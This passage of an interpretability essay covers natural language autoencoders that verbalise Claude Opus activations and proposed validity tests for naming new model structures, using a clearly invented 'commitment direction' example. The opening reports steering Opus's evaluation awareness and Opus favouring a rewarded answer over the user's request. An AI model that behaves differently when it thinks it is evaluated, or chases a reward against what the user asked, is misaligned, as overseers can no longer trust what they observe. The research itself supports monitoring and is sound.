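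Two interventions answer this objection better. In the first, steering Opus toward or away from evaluation awareness moved the NLA measure in the expected direction on all six evaluations tested. The prompts stayed the same, but the responses were new each time, so the text wasn't completely fixed. In the second, the user asked for an odd number while the system prompt offered a reward for even ones, and Opus usually gave an even number. The team changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in the NLA's description, reconstructed an activation from each version, and steered with the difference. Opus then gave odd numbers much more often, and steering with a random vector had less effect. The description had therefore captured something that influenced the choice, though the team reports that the original behavior was brittle and didn't appear through Anthropic's public interface.

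Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also concede that a language model that read the full input would probably do well on all the tests they used to track the NLA's progress, so those tests can't show that NLAs are uniquely useful. They add that the verbalizer could infer things the activation doesn't contain, and that its descriptions often include false details, such as quotations that appear nowhere in the text. They advise trusting general themes, and claims that recur across neighboring tokens, more than specifics. They checked this advice only on claims about the input, because nobody can look up what the model was thinking.

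### What a good reconstruction leaves open

*How robust are natural language autoencoders* trained two NLAs on Qwen2.5-7B, one starting from Claude's normal guesses and one from deliberately false ones. The first reached a fraction of variance explained (FVE) of 0.70 and the second 0.68, although a judge model rated only 0.7% of the second NLA's claims as plausible. The first NLA's share of plausible claims was higher but still low, having fallen from 21% to 7.6% during reinforcement learning.

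A mostly false description can still allow a good reconstruction if the reconstruction relies mainly on a few parts of it. Even when Claude invented everything else, it nearly always quoted the last words of the snippet correctly. An NLA trained only on the closing paragraph, which describes the last token, reached an FVE of 0.67. These were small experiments on an older model. Anthropic's NLA for Opus 4.6 was far more accurate, with 64% of its thematic claims and 24% of its specific details judged plausible, yet its FVE was only 0.61. In both cases, the quality of the reconstruction was a poor guide to whether the description was true.

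Denamganaï tested whether NLA descriptions could help someone choose between a true and a false account of an activation, using the reconstructor in place of a human reader. Descriptions of the right activation beat descriptions of other conversations in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative differed in a single claim, such as "copyright" for "trademark", the original won only 60.2% of the time, and the interval includes chance. Having an outside model reword the descriptions did little damage, which agrees with Anthropic's finding that the two modules hadn't developed a private code.

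The 60.2% may understate how well the reconstructor tells true claims from false ones, because Denamganaï assumed that the NLA's original claims were true. If only a fifth of them were, a perfect judge of truth that guessed whenever both versions were false would score $0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.5 = 60\%$. The experiment also covered only claims about the conversation, which a monitor could check by reading it.

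Denamganaï proposes a way to test claims that can't be checked against the text. Researchers would keep a transcript fixed and steer the model into one of two internal states while it processes the words. A monitor given only the transcript could do no better than chance at distinguishing the states, so any accuracy above chance would have to come from the activations. They would also need independent evidence that the steering produced the intended state, and would have to check that the steered activations still resembled those the verbalizer was trained on.

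## Which tests should be required before a structure counts as new?

In most of the cases so far, doubts about a new structure came from a comparison its discoverers had left out. In 2026 several groups proposed rules that would require researchers to run such comparisons, or at least disclose which ones they haven't run. But most of these rules only test whether a claim is true, and a true claim can describe something that was already known.

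### What the published proposals demand

The longest list of tests is on the website Mechanistic Validity, which has 26 criteria for claims that some component of a model carries out some computation. They cover the definition of the claim, causal evidence, generality, measurement and interpretation. Mechanistic Validity's *Verdicts* describes five tiers, from "proposed" to "validated (within scope)", rather than an overall score, and a claim's weakest kind of evidence limits its tier. A claim can leave the lowest tier only if researchers show that ablating the components it names changes the behavior more than ablating the same number of random components. The GPT-2 circuit for sentences about Mary and John is only on the second tier. The top tier contains little besides claims about toy networks, because it requires knowing what every component does.

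Mechanistic Validity's *Dependency Order* requires researchers to define the structure before testing it. If "the circuit" just means whatever the search returned, later tests have nothing to check. Researchers must also state in advance which metric, threshold and dataset would count against the claim. Mechanistic Validity's *Interpretive Validity* (2026) adds that they must test at least one alternative circuit and one alternative interpretation. One possible verdict, "construct dissolution", applies when nobody can distinguish the named structure from something else, such as a "bias circuit" from the circuit for knowledge about gender. This is close to a finding of jangle, where one thing has two names.

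But none of the 26 criteria requires a component to add anything to a measure researchers already had. A direction that duplicated output confidence could be reliable, affect behavior more than random directions do, and appear in many models, so it could reach the second tier or higher under its new name.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *The Proxy Presumption*, come closest to testing for novelty. They study measures of social concepts, such as creativity or bias, that researchers compute from vectors representing whole texts. They object to "measurement by renaming", in which researchers give a convenient quantity, such as cosine distance, the name of a social concept without further evidence. They propose five "Validity Cards" and treat two as the minimum. One reports whether the score is stable under small changes to the procedure. The other reports how much of the score is explained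 by topic, length and style, and whether the score still helps predict human judgments in a statistical model that includes those properties.

They tried both cards on a score for gratitude. Topic alone explained 78% of the score's variance, but adding the score to topic, length and style raised the AUROC from 0.966 to 0.983. This shows that the score contains more than a summary of the topic. It can't show that the score is new, because the baseline included no earlier measure of gratitude. Li and colleagues also examined 17 papers that propose measures of this kind. Eleven fully reported reliability, and none fully demonstrated discriminant validity. (The team calls this the jangle fallacy, although its example of two papers using "bias" for different mixtures is a jingle.)

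Two other proposals call for disclosure but set no pass mark. Under Lin and Liu's rule, authors can address each core assumption behind a causal claim by testing it, analyzing what happens if it fails, or stating what finding would count against it. The rule exempts authors who avoid causal language. This lets through many old measures with new names, because a statement like "we found an error-awareness direction" needn't be a causal claim.

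Joshi and colleagues propose that researchers name the exact quantity they are estimating, the interventions they used, and the set of explanations their evidence can't tell apart. That set helps in judging novelty, because if it includes both "error awareness" and "confidence", nobody yet has grounds for using two names. They also compared wording with evidence for 186 claims in 50 papers, and judged that readers could take about half of the claims as stronger than the evidence allowed.

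Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, reject a fixed checklist. They offer five principles that researchers should return to as results come in, and warn that every inference depends on how the measurement was made. One principle is to treat the unit of explanation, such as a neuron or a feature, as a hypothesis. They cite work in which independently trained sparse autoencoders found different features but much the same subspaces. In such a case, the subspace may deserve a name before any single feature does.

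In *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks*, Bugaud proposes a stricter test of prediction. A researcher would register a prediction before generating the test data, then check it blind on held-out models. This is a severe test of whether a mechanism is real, but a relabeled measure would pass it easily, because if output confidence predicts errors in ten models, the same measure under a new name will too.

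### Matching the tests to the claim

If every claim had to pass every test, almost none would qualify. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) rates four families of methods on falsifiability, reproducibility and predictability, and none currently meets all three. It makes more sense to set minimum requirements for each kind of novelty claim. In the table below, "synthesis" marks a requirement that draws on published methods but does not appear in this form in any of these proposals.

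| Requirement | New instrument | New quantity | New causal role | New interpretation | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name and test the nearest rivals | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mechanistic Validity for rival circuits and interpretations; synthesis for rival measures |
| Report reliability | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Li and colleagues; Mechanistic Validity |
| Use prompts chosen to separate the rivals | No | Yes | No | Yes | Mechanistic Validity for rival mechanisms; synthesis for rival measures |
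| Add more than a noisy copy of the old measure | No | Yes | No | No | Synthesis |
| Show a causal increment | No | No | Yes | No | Synthesis |
| Beat a null model | No | Yes | Yes | No | Mechanistic Validity; *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* |
| Repeat the result in a second model | If the name is general | If the name is general | If the name is general | If the name is general | Mechanistic Validity; Bugaud |

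A new instrument should agree with the old measure, so it shouldn't have to pass a test of whether they differ. It needs to agree well on held-out prompts and have a practical advantage, such as needing less compute or giving an earlier reading. A new quantity needs the most evidence, because calling it new means claiming that it differs from everything already measured. It doesn't need to show a causal effect beyond that of existing measures, since a quantity can be new even if no later layer uses it.

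To test a claim that a structure has a new causal role, the researcher measures how much it adds to the already known causes of the behavior. To test a new interpretation, the researcher uses prompts on which the rival explanations predict different results. For example, if rare names and ambiguous wording could both explain low confidence, clearly worded questions about obscure people would help decide between them.

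Null models matter because a raw score can look respectable by itself. Mechanistic Validity gives a hypothetical alignment score of 0.48, which falls within the published range for its method. The same procedure gives 0.38 on random directions and 0.33 on an untrained network, so the finding is the margin over these baselines, 0.10 or 0.15.

A structure needs to be tested in a second model only if its name is meant to apply beyond the first. For example, testing Llama 3.1 8B alone is enough for a paper about "a direction in Llama 3.1 8B", but not for one about "the error-awareness direction in language models".

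### An invented example: the commitment direction

Suppose a researcher asks a model 1,000 questions, challenges each answer ten times, and records how often the model keeps its answer. She finds a direction, read just before the model answers, that predicts this share. She calls it the commitment direction. Its nearest rival is output confidence. (The case and all its numbers are invented.)

The two scores correlate at 0.88 across the questions. Comparing paraphrases gives a reliability of 0.85 for output confidence and 0.91 for the direction, so the corrected correlation is

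$$\frac{0.88}{\sqrt{0.85 \times 0.91}} = 1.00.$$

Output confidence correlates with the share of answers kept at 0.61 and explains 37.2% of the variance in that share. The direction correlates with it at 0.632, and the two measures together explain 41.2%. With 1,000 questions, this 4-point gain is far larger than chance would produce. But adding a second reading of output confidence, taken from a paraphrase, instead of the direction gains 3 points. The remaining point could come from the direction being less noisy. Averaging output confidence over twenty paraphrases reduces its noise too. That average alone explains 43.4%, more than the original two measures together, and adding the direction to it gains less than 0.1 points.

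Next she looks for prompts on which commitment and confidence should differ. Questions with many right answers, like the earlier one about French rivers, lower output confidence, but the model should still defend whichever answer it gives. She writes 200 such questions and 200 matched questions with only one right answer. The model keeps its answer 88% and 89% of the time, respectively, so a measure of commitment should hardly change. But the direction's reading is 1.2 standard deviations lower on the questions with many answers, close to the 1.3 drop in output confidence, so here it tracks confidence rather than commitment.

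For the causal test, she fits a confidence direction in the same layer by the same method, and finds that its cosine with the commitment direction is 0.8. Without steering, the model keeps its answer in 60% of challenges to a fresh set of questions:

| Steering | Share of answers kept |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Commitment direction, strength 10 | 78% |
| Confidence direction, strength 8 | 77% |
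| Part of the commitment direction orthogonal to confidence, strength 6 | 60% |
| Random direction, strength 6 | 60% |

The causal increment is 1 point, with an interval from −2 to 4, and the orthogonal part has no effect. The direction predicts nothing in an untrained network, and every result repeats in a second model. Passing these last two tests doesn't support her claim that the direction is new, because a copy of output confidence would have passed them too.

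On this evidence, the commitment direction is a new way to measure confidence, not a new quantity. It is somewhat less noisy than a single output probability and is available before the model answers. "Pre-answer confidence direction" would be an accurate name. She may also have found a new causal role for confidence, if nobody had previously shown that raising it makes a model hold on to its answers.

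If the direction's value had stayed level on the questions with many right answers while output confidence fell, she would have had good evidence for a separate quantity, even with a correlation of 0.88.

### Objections to requiring tests

Thresholds for correlations are arbitrary because, as *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) observes, comparing correlations offers no principled point at which overlap becomes too much. This hardly matters in clear cases. The two dimensions of *The Software Infrastructure Attitude Scale (SIAS)* (2025), a questionnaire for software professionals, have a heterotrait-monotrait ratio of 0.596, well below the usual cut-offs, while the commitment direction's corrected correlation of 1.00 is above them all. For cases in between, it is better to test whether a direction adds more than a second measurement of confidence does, which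 needs no threshold beyond the usual allowance for chance.

When researchers need a cut-off, they can set it before seeing the data. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026) illustrates the alternative. It used six scales to rate explanations of AI decisions, including cognitive load and satisfaction, and many pairs exceeded the recommended limit of 0.85 to 0.90. The researchers kept the scales separate anyway, because the scales were reliable and earlier work had treated the concepts as distinct. Neither reason shows that the scales measure different things, since two copies of one scale can both be reliable and the test had cast doubt on the distinction made in earlier work.

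A more serious worry is that requiring tests too early will stifle exploration. Olah and Jermyn, in *Reflections on Qualitative Research*, point out that young sciences are often qualitative. Biologists discovered cells long before anyone could use white blood cell counts in cancer research, and the study of spectral lines became quantitative only when Bohr connected them with electrons. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* accordingly exempts work that aims to generate hypotheses, and *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* recommends that guidelines cover only the minimum and stay open to revision.

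These are good reasons to let researchers publish an observation before testing it, but weaker reasons to let them give it any name. "Spectral line" describes what an observer sees and doesn't refer to electrons, so physicists could keep the term after they explained the lines. An interpretability researcher can write about "the layer-15 direction that separates kept from abandoned answers" and save the name "commitment" for later. The tests also take fairly little compute. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, several null models need no more than one pass through the network, and researchers can reuse saved activations to estimate uncertainty.

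Others think usefulness matters more than novelty. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes how its interpretability team moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering toward problems where it can measure progress on practical tasks. But it also advises designing new methods only after baselines have failed, which amounts to a test of incremental validity. A pragmatist and a psychologist would therefore compare a new measure with existing ones in much the same way. They would disagree about whether the commitment direction's name matters, since it makes no difference to someone who only wants to predict which answers will survive a challenge.

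An auditor who combines readings of commitment and confidence as if they were independent will overstate the evidence, so whether two measures are distinct matters in practice. Joshi and colleagues add that success on a practice task carries over to new situations only if the evidence has ruled out explanations that would work on that task but fail elsewhere. Usefulness is also hard to predict. A reader commenting on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* doubted that Newton or Darwin could have foreseen how their theories would change the world.

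Sometimes a new name is valuable because it covers old things. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* describes two peer-reviewed studies that gave contradictory accounts of how small networks learn the operations of mathematical groups. A third paper brought them under one framework and showed that each was partly right. Such a framework may well deserve a name, but a test based only on new measurements would miss its value. It should instead be tested as a new interpretation, which must either predict something the separate accounts did not or explain the same results with fewer assumptions. Whoever proposes the name should also list the older names it replaces, so that it doesn't just add another name for the same thing.

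Measures can also overlap almost completely and still have different causes. Suppose training has rewarded the model for defending answers it gave with high probability. Commitment and confidence would then rise and fall together on nearly every prompt, even if separate parts of the network produced them. Correlations on ordinary questions couldn't reveal the separate causes, but an intervention might. The researcher could fine-tune a copy of the model to give in whenever a user objects, then check that its output probabilities have stayed the same. Activation along a direction should fall in the copy if the direction tracks commitment, but not if it tracks confidence. The possibility of separate causes is a reason to run this experiment, but doesn't justify using both names before someone has run it.

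Finally, a structure may fail a test because the test was poor. Mechanistic Validity notes that if an ablation has little effect, the component may be irrelevant, the ablation method may be unsuitable, or the prompts may not have engaged the mechanism. Hu and colleagues give examples of interventions that hide or exaggerate a component's contribution. When researchers ablate attention heads, later components can partly compensate, which hides the heads' contribution. In zebra finches, suddenly silencing one brain region stops normal singing because it also disturbs circuits further along, but birds with permanent damage to the region recover.

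A positive control, such as a planted difference between the two measures, shows whether the researcher's test can detect such a difference. If it can, failing to separate the real measures counts against the new name. If it can't, the verdict should be what Mechanistic Validity calls "underdetermined", and she should describe the experiment that would settle the question. Meanwhile, the structure should keep a name that describes how she found it, because going back to the old name could create a jingle, in which one name covers two things that later turn out to differ.
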